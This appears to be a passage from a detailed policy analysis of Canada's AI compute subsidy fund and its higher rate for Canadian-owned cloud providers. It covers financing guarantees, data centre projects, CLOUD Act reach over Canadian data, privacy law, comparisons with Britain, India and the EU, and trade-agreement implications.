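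An offtake agreement is a promise to buy what a facility will produce. Suppose the government promises to buy all the computing from a new 10 MW site for five years, at $158 million a year. The builder uses the contract to get a bank loan and builds the site, and the government resells the computing to start-ups. If it finds buyers for only 80 percent, it loses about $32 million that year. If prices fall by 44 percent, as much as Amazon cut them in 2025, it could resell the full capacity for only $88 million and would lose about $70 million.

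With a backstop, the start-ups sign the contracts themselves, and the government has to pay their bills only if they can't. If customers responsible for a fifth of the revenue go bankrupt and the provider can't replace them, the government owes up to $32 million. The start-ups bear the risk of falling prices, because they must keep paying the price they agreed to.

| | Offtake agreement | Backstop |
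|---|---|---|
| Who promises to buy | The government, or a group it organises | The start-ups |
| When the government loses money | It can't resell everything, or prices fall | Customers fail to pay |
| Cost if all goes well | None, if it resells at the price it paid | None, apart from running the scheme |

The two can also work together. According to Scott, the government seems likely to group companies together and guarantee a buyer for the computing they have signed up for. It has used similar tools for carbon capture and mining projects.

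Unsettled details include how long the guarantees would last, which companies could join, and whether providers would have to pass the fund's ownership tests. The government will need to limit its risk. At $3 per chip per hour, 500 MW of computing would cost about $7.9 billion a year. Even a backstop that paid out on 5 percent of that would cost almost $400 million a year.

It is also unclear whether the 500 MW has to come from new data centres. If the government guaranteed purchases at sites that builders could finance without the guarantee, start-ups would get a place in the queue, but Canada would get no extra capacity.

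Mullin thinks 500 MW is a reasonable target but expects it could be only a small share of demand by 2028 or 2029. It would be more than a third of what Shandal and colleagues estimate Canadian users will need in 2030, so Mullin may be expecting faster growth or including foreign customers.

The government's record gives reason for doubt. The Logic reported that the government was already considering revenue guarantees and offtake agreements in 2025, and that an earlier $15 billion scheme for data centres never launched.

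A guarantee cannot supply electricity either. The Logic reported that British Columbia and Quebec are rationing power to data centres. Alberta set aside 1,200 MW for large new users, and two projects had taken 95 percent of it by July 2025, according to BLACKSTART, a site that sells information to data centre suppliers. Projects needing more than 16,000 MW in total were still waiting.

Bell's chief executive, Mirko Bibic, said the company chose Saskatchewan mainly for its available power, according to Policy Options. He also said no public money would go into building the data centre. But the province has committed three of its publicly owned companies to the project and backed a $2.6 billion refurbishment of coal plants, partly to supply it. Policy Options criticised the province for taking these risks with no guarantee of an adequate return. Ottawa could face the same criticism if its guarantees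 mainly help builders that would have found customers anyway.

### Which projects could help before March 2030?

The last column in this table is a judgment based on the owners, tenants and dates known so far.

| Project | Owner or backers | Size | Timing | Use to the fund's recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell, near Regina | Bell, with American tenants | 300 MW | $1.3 billion of spending in 2026 | Probably at the 50 percent rate |
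| Bell's larger Saskatchewan plan | Bell | 1.2 GW | Planned | Depends on the tenants |
| Telus, British Columbia | Telus | Three large data centres | Federal partnership announced in May 2026 | Good, if they open in time |
| Hypertec and 5C, LaSalle, Quebec | Hypertec | Up to 3 MW | Planned | Good, but very small |
| Keephills, Alberta | TransAlta, CPP Investments, Brookfield | 230 MW | Construction around 2027–28 | Depends on the tenants |
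| Greenlight, Alberta | Pembina, Kineticor and others, including Meta | 907 MW | Construction around 2027–28 | Poor |
| Public supercomputer | A university or non-profit | Perhaps 20 MW | Mid-2028 at the earliest | Good for research and training |

Bell's site near Regina shows why Canadian ownership of a data centre is not enough to qualify for the fund's preference. Hemmadi reports in *Bell goes even bigger on AI with a huge Saskatchewan data centre* that Bell is leasing the site to Cerebras and CoreWeave, two American "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out computing for AI. Bell is spending $1.7 billion for 300 MW, or less than $6 million per megawatt. That is far too little to include the chips, so the tenants presumably bring their own. If the Halifax company rented a chip there from CoreWeave, it would still get only 50 percent, because its provider would be American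 even though the building is Canadian-owned.

Bell now aims for 1.2 GW in Saskatchewan. An earlier BetaKit headline puts the cost of that buildout at $50 billion, or about $42 million per megawatt. That is close to Brookfield's figure for a data centre with its chips included, so Bell may be counting its tenants' equipment or planning to buy some itself. If Bell sold time on its own chips, the site could become the country's largest source of sovereign compute. Two percent of its capacity would be enough for all the fund's recipients.

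The government has funded a similar arrangement. It committed up to $240 million to Cohere for a data centre project, as *Canadian sovereign AI* notes, and Cohere arranged to use CoreWeave's centre in Cambridge, Ontario.

Greenlight, the largest of the Alberta projects, is unlikely to help much. BLACKSTART lists Meta among the project's companies, and Meta can easily use hundreds of megawatts itself.

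The Telus sites in British Columbia look more promising, because Telus should qualify as a sovereign provider and already sells computing to businesses. When the government announced the partnership, Solomon said the project would give Canadian innovators and businesses the compute they need. That will depend on how much space Telus keeps for small customers, since Rimouski filled up and large companies could fill the new sites.

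The government has also been looking for more projects of this kind. ISED's *Enabling large-scale sovereign AI data centres* invited proposals until February 2026 for sites of more than 100 MW, with non-binding agreements to follow. Applicants had to explain who would own and control the project and how it would serve Canadian researchers and industry.

New projects on that scale may open too late for the fund. According to The Logic, Ian Rae, chief executive of the Toronto company Aptum, told the government's AI task force that a 100 MW data centre takes about five years to bring online, or two if governments approve sites in advance. A project that started when Solomon announced the expansion would open in late 2031 if it took five years, well after the programme ends. If it took two, it would open in late 2028, about 16 months before the programme ends.

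Winners of the health call will need compute in 2027, so they will have to rely on existing capacity or small additions to it. Hypertec's LaSalle site will be open to start-ups, but it will also serve researchers and the company's own tests, and its 3 MW can power only about 1,800 H100s. The Logic reports that Denvr, a Calgary company that spent years setting up computing capacity for others, is now building its own. Providers of this size may matter more to the fund than the gigawatt projects, because a $1.2 million customer is worth their time.

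### The public supercomputer

The public supercomputer is the one large project meant for Canadian researchers and companies from the start. Applications to build it closed on 1 June 2026, and ISED wants the builder to offer substantial service within 18 months of signing its agreement. If the two sides signed in January 2027, companies could start using the machine around July 2028, when the fund would have 20 months left. The agreement depends on Parliament approving the money.

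At $40 million per megawatt, the programme's $890 million would buy about 22 MW, or roughly 13,000 H100s. The machine could be smaller unless the builder's partners add funds, because the money also has to cover running costs and ISED warns applicants that prices for the best GPUs have risen sharply.

The supercomputer's operator may sell computing time to industry if it reinvests the revenue, according to *Canada needs a builder for one of the world's most powerful supercomputers* (Hemmadi, 2026). A recipient might be able to claim the cost of that time from the fund, if ISED accepts a university or non-profit as a sovereign provider. The Halifax company could use the supercomputer to train a new version of its software, but would probably need another provider to run the finished product for hospitals, because ISED is building it for research and development.

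## Does Canadian ownership keep data under Canadian control?

Canadian ownership keeps data only partly under Canadian control. Canadian owners decide what a provider charges, what it builds and whom it serves, and no foreign parent can switch the service off. But an American court can order some Canadian-owned providers to hand over a customer's data. That power depends largely on the provider's business in the United States. Bell and Telus, the two companies most likely to qualify for the 80 percent rate, both have large American operations.

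### Three kinds of sovereignty

Shared Services Canada's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing from the federal government's IT department for its minister, describes three kinds of digital sovereignty. Technological sovereignty means being able to choose technology without depending too heavily on monopolies or foreign-controlled vendors. Operational sovereignty means controlling how digital services run, without foreign interference. Data sovereignty means that data complies with national law and stays under the country's "jurisdiction and control".

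Geist compared the fund's definition with all three kinds of sovereignty and found it strongest on technology and operations. The higher rate creates demand for domestic providers, which reduces dependence on foreign ones. The rule on Canadian decision-making addresses at least part of operational sovereignty.

Geist's main criticism concerns data. The definition arguably meets the department's wording, because Canadian courts can enforce Canadian law against a Canadian company that keeps its data in Canada. But two countries can claim jurisdiction over the same data. For example, a judge in Montreal could order a provider to protect a hospital's heart scans while a judge in New York orders it to hand them over.

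### How the CLOUD Act works

The CLOUD Act grew out of Microsoft's refusal to give American investigators emails that it stored in Ireland. The case went to the US Supreme Court, but Congress passed the Act in March 2018, before the court could rule. Providers under US jurisdiction must now produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it. Hemmings, Srinivasan and Swire (2020), in *Defining the Scope of “Possession, Custody, or Control”*, concluded that Congress had mostly confirmed what American courts were already doing. The U.S. Department of Justice says that the Act did not change which providers fall under US jurisdiction.

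If the FBI were investigating insurance fraud and wanted heart scans that the Halifax company keeps with its cloud provider, it would normally need a warrant to get the files themselves. A judge would have to find probable cause that the files contain evidence of a crime. The FBI could not use the Act to browse a Canadian start-up's data for trade secrets.

The court also needs jurisdiction over the provider. It has jurisdiction over American companies and over foreign companies with an American office, according to *Application of the CLOUD Act to EU Entities* (Ramos, Maciejewski and Jongen, 2022), a legal memo for the Dutch justice ministry. It may also have jurisdiction over a foreign company that does enough business with Americans, but no fixed threshold exists. In a 2018 trademark case, an appeals court decided that a German company's 156 American customers over three years were enough,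 although it called the case close. The company had no American office, did not advertise in the United States and accepted payment only in euros.

Finally, the provider must have possession, custody or control of the scans. Congress did not define the phrase, so Hemmings and colleagues looked at how courts had interpreted it elsewhere. They found that judges consider legal control, such as a parent company's right to give orders to its subsidiary, and day-to-day control, meaning the practical ability to get the data. A contractor that routinely handles another company's files can have control of them without owning any part of that company.

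The test is legal control, which ownership can give a company. Hemmings and colleagues suggest, by analogy with American banking law, that a 25 percent stake might sometimes be enough for control. If an American cloud company owned 30 percent of a Toronto provider, the provider might qualify for the 80 percent rate even though a US court could order the American company to produce data held by the provider. The order would be less likely to succeed if the Canadian majority owner objected.

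A provider can ask the judge to cancel an order on the grounds that it conflicts with another country's law. The Bank of Nova Scotia tried this in the 1980s, after American prosecutors served its Miami branch with a subpoena for records held in the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands and Antigua. The court weighed the foreign secrecy laws against the needs of a drug investigation, ruled for the prosecutors and held the bank in contempt for failing to produce the documents. Ramos and colleagues report that in a later case a court fined a foreign entity US$50,000 for each day it refused to comply with a subpoena.

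### Three places to store the scans

The answers in this table are estimates, since the outcome of a real case would depend on how the provider runs its business.

| Provider | Rate | Can a US court reach it? | Would an order produce the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Montreal data centres | 50% | Yes | Almost certainly |
| Bell or Telus | Probably 80% | Probably | Depends on who can access the data |
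| Canadian-owned cloud with no US business | 80% | Probably not | Only through Canadian authorities |

Investigators seeking data from Amazon can serve an order on the American parent company, which controls the Canadian subsidiary. Storing the data in Canada doesn't prevent this. *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?* (Appleton, 2026) cites a Microsoft executive who told the French Senate under oath in June 2025 that the company could not guarantee it would never send French government data to American authorities without France's permission. Microsoft has since promised to challenge American orders for Canadian data, but it might lose those challenges.

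Bell and Telus are harder to judge. Bell's parent company, BCE, bought Ziply Fiber, an internet provider in four American states, for about $5 billion in August 2025. Telus has a subsidiary in Las Vegas with more than 1,600 employees. Appleton thinks BCE is now "almost certainly" within reach of the CLOUD Act. He also counts the companies' New York stock listings and American shareholders as ties to the United States.

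Ramos and colleagues see more ways for such companies to keep data out of reach of American orders. A foreign company can do so even if it owns an American subsidiary, provided it has too few American contacts of its own and the subsidiary has no control over the data. When a company's American business is limited, they also expect courts to look for a link between that business and the case. A stock listing has little to do with storing a hospital's scans, so it seems a weak basis for an order.

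Ziply's technicians in Oregon presumably can't open files in Bell's Canadian data centres, but a court would also look at how closely the companies work together. Hemmings and colleagues cite a 1979 uranium case in which a judge found that an American subsidiary controlled its Canadian parent's documents because the two shared directors and executives and ran their uranium business as one unit. Bell could reduce the risk by giving its AI cloud separate management and blocking all access from the United States.

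A cloud company in Calgary with no American parent, office or customers is the safest of the three. American investigators could still ask for the scans under the mutual legal assistance treaty between the two countries. Officials in Ottawa would check the request against Canadian law and, if necessary, ask a Canadian court for an order. The FBI might still get the scans, but a Canadian judge could refuse to release them.

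The Calgary company could easily lose this protection, for example by taking on American customers or hiring an American firm to manage its servers remotely. Ramos and colleagues advise against giving American employees access to sensitive data, because an employee who receives a subpoena might comply without telling the company.

Canadian providers that avoid the United States also find it harder to grow. Geist (2025), in *The Catch-22 of Canadian Digital Sovereignty*, argues that small Canadian providers may escape American jurisdiction but lack the resources to compete, while larger ones have the resources but also have ties to the United States. Small providers may also struggle to pay for good security, and for many hospitals, criminals stealing patient records are probably a bigger threat than an American warrant.

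If the Halifax company sells its software to clinics in Boston, an American court might also be able to order the company itself to produce the scans, whichever cloud it uses.

### How likely is an order?

Such orders appear to be rare. *Data sovereignty in light of the CLOUD Act* (Fekete and Salloum, 2025) found no documented cases of foreign authorities obtaining Canadian companies' data from cloud services. A legal commentary on Mondaq reaches a similar conclusion, based partly on large cloud providers' published reports on government requests. But those reports don't usually show how many requests concern data in Canada, and American courts can forbid a provider to tell its customer about an order, so the lack of known cases is reassuring but doesn't rule out secret ones.

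### The government's own warning

A year before ISED published the fund's definition, the Treasury Board, which sets rules for federal departments, warned in its digital sovereignty framework that foreign courts might still claim jurisdiction over data that a department keeps in Canada or entrusts to a Canadian supplier. According to Canadian Press' *Data stored in Canada can be subject to foreign courts* (2025), the framework concludes that the government has full legal control only if it runs a service itself or uses a provider that operates completely under Canadian jurisdiction. The Logic reported that the Treasury Board also considered total digital autonomy impossible.

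It is fair to judge the fund partly on whether it keeps data under Canadian control, because in the June strategy the government complained that companies' most sensitive data was ending up outside Canadian jurisdiction. ISED could answer that the fund is meant to build a Canadian industry, and that a Canadian provider with an American subsidiary still helps to do that.

Shared Services Canada has tried a stricter definition. When it asked companies for information about a sovereign cloud for government, it wanted vendors that no foreign law could compel to provide access to data, even through a parent company, according to Info-Tech Research Group's *Digital Sovereignty*. If ISED adopted that test, Bell and Telus might lose the 80 percent rate, and the fund's customers would have far less capacity to choose from. It would be more practical to keep the current test and make providers disclose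 their American subsidiaries, contractors and remote access, so that customers with sensitive data could decide for themselves.

### Canada's own orders, and a possible agreement

Canada also claims access to data that companies store abroad. In 2025, a Canadian judge upheld an RCMP demand for data from OVHcloud, a French cloud provider, because the company does business in Canada. American courts use essentially the same argument against foreign companies. According to FIPA, a British Columbia privacy group, the Treasury Board acknowledges in its framework that most countries, including Canada and the United States, have laws that allow such demands.

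Geist would rather change Canadian law than rely on Canadian data centres. If companies faced serious penalties in Canada for obeying a foreign order, an American judge might narrow the order to avoid the conflict. But the Bank of Nova Scotia's experience suggests that such a law would not always work.

Canada and the United States have been negotiating an agreement on access to data since 2022. Talks were continuing in May 2026, according to Citizen Lab's *Trump Wants to Tap Your Phone. Ottawa Might Let Him* (2026). The agreement would let police in each country send some orders directly to providers in the other, without going through the treaty process. An article in Lawfare supports such an agreement because Canadian police need evidence from American technology companies and the current process is slow. Appleton reports that British authorities made more than 20,000 requests to American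 providers in two years under a similar agreement, mostly to intercept communications.

Khoo and Robertson (2025), in *Canada-U.S. Cross-Border Surveillance Negotiations Raise Constitutional and Human Rights Whirlwind*, warn that American police could demand personal data from any cloud provider in Canada with some ties to the United States. ICCLR (2022), a Canadian criminal law research centre, expected a Canada-U.S. agreement to bar American requests for data about Canadian citizens and permanent residents. That would protect most of the people in a Canadian hospital's records from requests under the agreement. But American courts would probably keep their existing power over providers within their jurisdiction, so a patient's scans could still be at risk if the hospital stored them with Amazon.

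Bill C-22, which had reached a Senate committee by November 2026, could prepare the way for an agreement. It would also let Ottawa require technology providers to build surveillance capabilities into their systems. Canadian control over data therefore includes access by Canadian police, which some customers may not want either.

### What Canadian ownership does secure

*From Sovereignty to Control* (2026), by the Washington technology think tank ITIF, recommends separating questions that the word "sovereignty" combines. The answers may differ on who can read the data, who can manage the system, whether the service will continue and who earns the money.

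Canadian ownership helps most with keeping services running. If the US government ordered American companies to stop serving a Canadian customer, Amazon would have to obey, and its Canadian subsidiary would probably do the same. After the United States imposed sanctions on the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in 2025, the prosecutor lost access to a Microsoft email account, although Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court. In a similar dispute, a Canadian-owned provider could keep running the Halifax company's software, at least for a while, but it might still give in if it had a large American business to protect.

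Canadian owners can also choose to expand in Canada when a foreign parent company would rather build elsewhere, and a Canadian government has more influence over them. But only part of the money stays in Canada. Brookfield's estimates imply that computing equipment makes up about three-quarters of the cost of an AI data centre, and Canada imports most of the chips. Bell and Telus also pay dividends to shareholders abroad.

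### What encryption can and can't do

A company can protect stored data by encrypting it and keeping the keys. If the Halifax company encrypts its scans before uploading them, its provider has only unreadable files to hand over. Ramos and colleagues note that the CLOUD Act does not require providers to be able to decrypt data, and that prosecutors might struggle to show that a provider without the keys has control of the scans. An Amazon customer who encrypts stored files this way may therefore be better protected than a customer of Canadian-owned Bell who leaves the keys with the provider.

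AI makes this harder because the chips have to work on readable data. To train its model, the Halifax company must decrypt each batch of scans on the provider's machines, and the keys or the decrypted data may be in memory there for weeks. Someone with enough access to those machines could copy either. The company also has to decrypt the model, which may be its most valuable property, whenever it runs the model. Methods for computing on encrypted data are far too slow for training a large model.

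Encryption still shortens the period of risk. If a court order arrives a month after training ends and the company has deleted the decrypted copies, the provider has nothing readable to hand over. When the finished software checks a new scan, it needs a decrypted copy for only a few seconds.

Some newer chips, including Nvidia's H100, also offer "confidential computing", which isolates a customer's data so that the cloud provider's staff can't read it while the chip is processing it. This reduces the need to trust the provider, but the customer still has to trust the American companies that design the chips and their security software. Confidential computing can also slow the work, and some providers don't offer it.

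### Why this matters for the health call

The first companies to apply for the 80 percent rate will be in health and life sciences, and many of them handle patient records. The fund's definition does not replace provincial privacy law, so a hospital still has to check whether a sovereign provider is safe enough.

Ontario's Personal Health Information Protection Act does not generally require hospitals to keep records in Canada. Hospitals must take reasonable steps to prevent theft, loss and unauthorised disclosure, and they remain responsible when a contractor handles the records. An Ontario hospital could therefore buy the Halifax company's software whether it runs at Amazon in Montreal or at Bell, if the safeguards are good enough. Its privacy officer will want to know who holds the encryption keys, who can log in from abroad and whether the provider would tell the hospital about a foreign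 order, none of which can be inferred from the provider's entitlement to the 80 percent rate.

Quebec has stricter rules on moving data. Before a business sends personal information outside the province, it must assess how sensitive the information is, what it will be used for, how well the safeguards work and what laws apply at the destination. The business can send the information only if it would be adequately protected, and only under a written agreement.

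Quebec's rules can conflict with the fund's incentives. Suppose a Montreal company collects heart readings from wearable sensors. If it trains a model at a sovereign provider in Ontario, it must carry out Quebec's assessment for transfers out of the province. If it uses Amazon's data centre in Montreal and nobody outside Quebec can access the readings, it might not need that assessment. Yet the fund would pay up to 80 percent of the bill in Ontario but only 50 percent in Montreal, where Amazon's American parent could be ordered to hand over the data.

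Removing names and health card numbers before uploading the readings would reduce the harm from any disclosure, whether to a court or a thief. This is inexpensive and works with every provider. But dates, locations and unusual conditions can still identify a patient, so privacy law may still apply.

### American chips and software

Canadian providers depend on American technology, and the fund's definition doesn't require them to reduce that dependence. Brookings (2026) describes choke points throughout the AI supply chain, from minerals and chips to models and applications. Software makes it harder to switch chips. Shannon (2026) points out in a campaign blog post, *Canada's AI data centre push isn't about sovereignty*, that developers have written much of their AI code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system.

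If Washington stopped Nvidia from selling chips to Canada, existing data centres would keep running on the chips and software they already had. The damage would build up as providers lost access to spare parts, security updates and newer chips. If 5 percent of a provider's 1,000 chips failed each year and it could not replace them, about 860 would still work after three years. Customers might notice the chips' age before the failures, because competitors abroad would have faster ones. Providers that had not yet bought their chips would suffer most, and the 500 megawatts of sovereign compute in the November budget would be almost impossible to deliver.

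Such a ban seems unlikely. When the United States planned worldwide limits on AI chip exports in January 2025, it exempted Canada and 17 other allies, and it dropped the plan that May. But the exemption was the US government's decision, and Canadian ownership of a data centre would not have changed it.

Companies that use a Canadian-owned cloud provider can also depend on foreign software that runs outside that provider's servers. Policy Options argues that infrastructure alone can't make a country sovereign and criticises federal buyers for not asking which country's laws apply to a software supplier's parent company. If the Halifax company trained its model at a sovereign provider but used an American language model to write each patient's report, it might send the patient's results to an American company every time a doctor ordered a scan.

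Brookings recommends "managed interdependence", which includes finding out where a country depends on others, using more than one supplier and making software easier to move. For the Halifax company, this could mean testing its software on a second type of chip and keeping a copy of an open model that it can run itself, which would keep working even if the developer cut off access to newer versions. Chips are harder to replace because the best-known alternative to Nvidia, AMD, is also American. A company that switched would be safer from an Nvidia price increase but just as exposed to a US export ban.

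## How do other governments help AI companies get compute, and what do trade rules allow?

Britain and the European Union give selected companies time on public supercomputers, and India subsidises the price of chips at approved private providers. None of them appears to pay a company more for choosing a domestically owned cloud, as Canada's fund now does. Canada's trade agreement with the United States and Mexico probably allows this, because it exempts most subsidies from its equal-treatment rules. But the US government has already listed a similar Japanese subsidy as a trade barrier.

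### Britain

The British government launched its £500 million Sovereign AI fund on 16 April 2026. The fund buys shares in AI companies and helps them with visas, government contracts and computing time, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government announces backing of British AI companies under new sovereign fund* (2026). The companies get this time on public supercomputers at the universities of Bristol and Cambridge, which the UK government's *AIRR compute opportunity* describes as a national cluster.

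In the first round, a start-up could get up to 1 million chip-hours (one chip running for one hour), according to UK Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment*. At $3 per chip-hour, the maximum would be worth about $3 million. Applicants had to do substantial AI research and development in Britain and work in one of six fields, including health and life sciences. The listed conditions did not include British ownership. The fund has also invested in Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company set up by Google's parent, Alphabet.

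In the first three months, more than 200 applicants asked for over 67 million chip-hours, as UK Sovereign AI reported in *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). That is equivalent to running about 7,600 chips nonstop for a year. The government responded in June by doubling the compute set aside for start-ups. Its first allocations went to only six companies, according to Computer Weekly, and the initial round has since closed.

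Some of the six companies gave the British government a right of first refusal, or the first chance to invest when they next raise money. If one of them becomes valuable, taxpayers could share in the gain. ISED gets no such option in return for a grant, and even recipients of its repayable contributions pay back only the original sum.

Small British businesses can also apply to the national research funder for 20,000 chip-hours, which they must use within three months, according to UKRI. Those hours are worth about $60,000, less than the smallest project Canada's fund accepts.

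### India

India relies on private companies to supply the chips. Under the IndiaAI Mission, 14 government-approved providers offer more than 38,000 GPUs from data centres in Mumbai, Noida and other Indian cities, according to Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity*. Start-ups and universities pay about 65 rupees per GPU-hour, or roughly one Canadian dollar, as *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026) reports. Government bodies can also apply. Descriptions of the scheme do not mention an ownership test for providers.

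India's government covers 40 percent of the cost of most projects, including running a finished model for customers, and the full cost for companies building foundation models, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*. If 65 rupees is the price after the 40 percent subsidy, the provider receives about 108 rupees, or $1.65. That is far below $3, although some of the chips may be less powerful than an H100.

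Cheap chips have not attracted many users. Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026) counted just over 300 users in February, almost a year after the portal opened, and 15,114 GPUs in use, about 40 percent of the total. The institution suspects bureaucracy is part of the problem. Start-ups need official recognition and AI experience to apply, and a committee reviews any request for 5,000 GPU-hours or more. Of the 190 projects approved by March, 78 were with government entities and 46 with start-ups and small businesses.

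India has allocated 13.3 billion rupees (about $200 million) in compute subsidies so far, according to IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users*. Executives and researchers told Business Standard (2026) that subsidised compute was an important step but unlikely to close India's gap in AI by itself.

### The European Union

The EU buys supercomputers through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which had procured 12 by April 2026 (EuroHPC JU, 2026). Small AI companies can use the machines for innovation free of charge, and other businesses can pay for time. Companies must be from the EU or an associated country, according to the funding site Granted AI.

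*Access calls for AI Factories*, published by the operators of the LUMI supercomputer in Finland, lists three ways to get computing time. Beginners can get a small amount within two working days. More experienced users can request up to 50,000 GPU-hours and get approval within four working days. Companies that need more must apply by one of several cut-off dates and can use the time for up to a year. Figures on how many small companies have used these routes are hard to find, so it is unclear whether the fast approvals have led to more use than in India.

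European ownership matters more in a separate proposal. On 3 June 2026, the day before Canada released "AI for All", the European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act, partly because European providers' share of their home cloud market has fallen from about 29 percent in 2017, according to Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026). It would create four levels of sovereignty for the cloud services that public bodies buy. Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* summarises them as follows:

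- Level 1: the infrastructure is in the EU.
- Level 2: the provider can show that it is independent of countries outside the EU.
- Level 3: the provider also meets tests of European ownership, control and personnel.
- Level 4: the whole supply chain is transparent and free from outside interference.

The European Parliament and member governments still have to agree on the law, and it would govern public purchasing rather than subsidies for start-ups. But ISED could adapt the idea. Canada's fund would probably pay the same 80 percent for Bell, which has a large American business, as for a Calgary cloud company with no American ties. With a scale that had more levels, the fund could pay most for the provider that is hardest for a US court to reach. More levels would also mean more paperwork for providers and more disputes over which level they had reached.

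### What the Halifax company would get

At $3 an hour, the Halifax heart-scan company's $1.2 million would buy 400,000 chip-hours. The next table compares what the company would pay for those hours under each programme, if it met the conditions and won support. The Canadian figures assume a grant.

| Programme | Cost to the company | Who owns the machines | Does domestic ownership matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
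| Canada, sovereign provider | $240,000 | Private providers | Yes, for the provider |
| Canada, foreign-owned provider | $600,000 | Private providers | Yes, it lowers the rate |
| Britain | Probably nothing | Public institutions | No, but research must be in Britain |
| India | About $400,000 | Approved private providers | No known ownership test |
| European Union | Nothing | Public bodies | Companies must come from eligible countries |

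Free supercomputer time is the best offer for a company that only wants to train a model, but it is much less useful for running one. The Halifax company receives scans from hospitals every day and can't stop reading them when its year on a public machine ends. Canada and India both subsidise compute for running models, and Canadian companies can keep the same provider after the subsidy ends.

Canadian companies also have the widest choice, because they can negotiate with any eligible provider and pick one whose software suits their product. A British or European start-up has to adapt its work to the public machine it gets and wait if the machine is full. With more than 200 applications for a small number of places, many British start-ups will have to rent compute elsewhere.

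The EU approves compute requests fastest, taking four working days for those of up to 50,000 chip-hours. The smallest project Canada's fund accepts is $100,000, which would buy about 33,000 chip-hours, within the EU's limit. ISED took months over its first-phase applications. It could set up a similar fast route for small projects, where a mistake would cost relatively little, and keep the full competition for million-dollar requests.

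Costs are harder to compare. A government that builds a supercomputer pays for it whether or not anyone uses it, and any time it gives to start-ups is unavailable to university researchers. But if the machine is always busy, an hour on it may cost less than an hour rented from a company that needs to make a profit. Canada pays only for computing that companies have bought, but its bill rises with the provider's price. India's approved list gives users known prices and providers without requiring the government to own the chips.

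Of the four designs, Canada's is the most generous to domestic cloud providers. Free time on public machines brings private cloud providers no revenue and may take customers away from them. India's programme brings business to its approved providers, but Canada's also gives domestic providers a 30-point advantage over foreign-owned competitors.

### A subsidy condition is not a data law

Canada could favour Canadian data centres by legally requiring companies to store their data in the country, or by paying companies that choose to do so. The Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA) treats these differently. In its digital trade chapter, the three countries promise not to make companies use local computing facilities "as a condition for conducting business" (Global Affairs Canada, *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*). Under the definitions in the International Trade Administration's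 *Chapter 19 Digital Trade* (2023), the promise protects foreign suppliers and investors, so it covers Amazon and its Canadian subsidiary.

The fund sets no such condition. The Halifax company can turn down the subsidy, train its model in Virginia and keep selling its software in Canada, as long as it follows privacy law.

The services chapter requires each country to treat the others' suppliers no less favourably than its own in similar circumstances, but it does not apply to subsidies, including government-supported loans and guarantees. The exemption should therefore cover repayable contributions as well as grants. Without it, paying 80 percent for Telus and 50 percent for Amazon would be hard to reconcile with the equal-treatment rule.

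Amazon's Canadian subsidiary falls under the investment chapter, which has a similar promise of equal treatment and a similar exemption. That chapter also limits the conditions a government can attach to a subsidy. Canada may not, for example, require a foreign-owned company to buy Canadian goods or favour Canadian technology. The banned conditions do not include buying Canadian services, and renting chips by the hour is normally a service. American lawyers might argue that a cloud platform is also technology, and this is the most likely weak point in Canada's case. Canada could answer that the rule has an exception for legitimate public welfare objectives.

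The World Trade Organization's services agreement offers Canada less protection, because it has no general exemption for subsidies. A country that has promised equal treatment in a sector normally has to extend it to subsidies, unless it reserved the right not to. The outcome for Canada would depend on whether its 1990s commitments on computer services cover renting AI chips, and on any limits it attached to those commitments. The agreement's exemption for government purchasing probably wouldn't help, since the companies buy the compute and ISED only reimburses them.

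### What Washington has objected to

No US official or industry group appears to have objected to the fund itself, but its new terms are only days old. The US government has already criticised similar Canadian policies. The annual report on trade barriers from the US trade representative's office (USTR, 2026), released on 31 March, listed Canada's plans for a sovereign government cloud for the first time. The complaint was about Shared Services Canada's proposal to buy cloud services only from providers beyond the reach of foreign data laws.

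*The Global Battle for Data Control* (Geist, 2026) goes through the report country by country. The closest parallel to Canada's fund is a Japanese programme worth 72.5 billion yen (about $628 million) that helps domestic companies buy GPUs and build AI infrastructure. The US objects that the programme largely excludes foreign companies. Canada's fund is milder because it pays customers rather than providers and still covers half the bill at an American company's Canadian subsidiary. Even so, if the US objects to Japan's subsidy, it would probably object to Canada's too.

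The ownership test could also cause trade friction with the US. The same US report criticised the Buy Canadian policy for requiring American companies to share details about their boards or prove that a Canadian subsidiary was independent of its US parent, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Buy Canadian policy flagged by U.S. as trade irritant* (2026). Under the fund's definition, a subsidiary with an American parent can't qualify for the higher rate, however independent it is.

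By contrast, the US government promotes part of Britain's programme to American companies. The International Trade Administration's *UK AI Sovereign Fund Grant* (2026) says groups that include non-British companies can apply for grants, and repeats Britain's description of sovereign AI as "about leverage, not control".

Industry complaints can quickly become US policy. The US government had by March adopted much of the argument that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, an American technology lobby group, submitted in November 2025, according to Policy Options. Comments for the next report on trade barriers closed on 29 October 2026, four weeks before ISED announced the new rates. American companies can also comment on the review of CUSMA until 12 January 2027, according to ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* (2026).

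That review is taking place during a trade dispute between Canada and the United States. On 1 July 2026, the United States declined to extend the agreement, as Van Dyk (2026) reported in *U.S. declines CUSMA renewal, cites deal’s ‘shortcomings’*. The agreement remains in force, with annual reviews. Canada suspended trade talks in August. In September, it imposed new tariffs on American goods, and the United States announced import bans on some Canadian goods. Even if Canada has a good legal defence of the 80 percent rate, the United States could still demand changes as part of a wider deal.

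Steve Verheul, Canada's former chief trade negotiator, does not expect Washington to drop its complaints about digital sovereignty. He told Karadeglija (2026), in *U.S. won't drop digital issues in trade talks*, that it is difficult to design a policy Americans won't call discriminatory because so many of the largest digital companies are American. The fund has this problem too, since most of the business that the higher rate could redirect probably belongs to American clouds, even though the fund treats France's OVHcloud the same way as Amazon. Verheul suggests working with allies that have similar interests, and Japan and the EU are obvious candidates.

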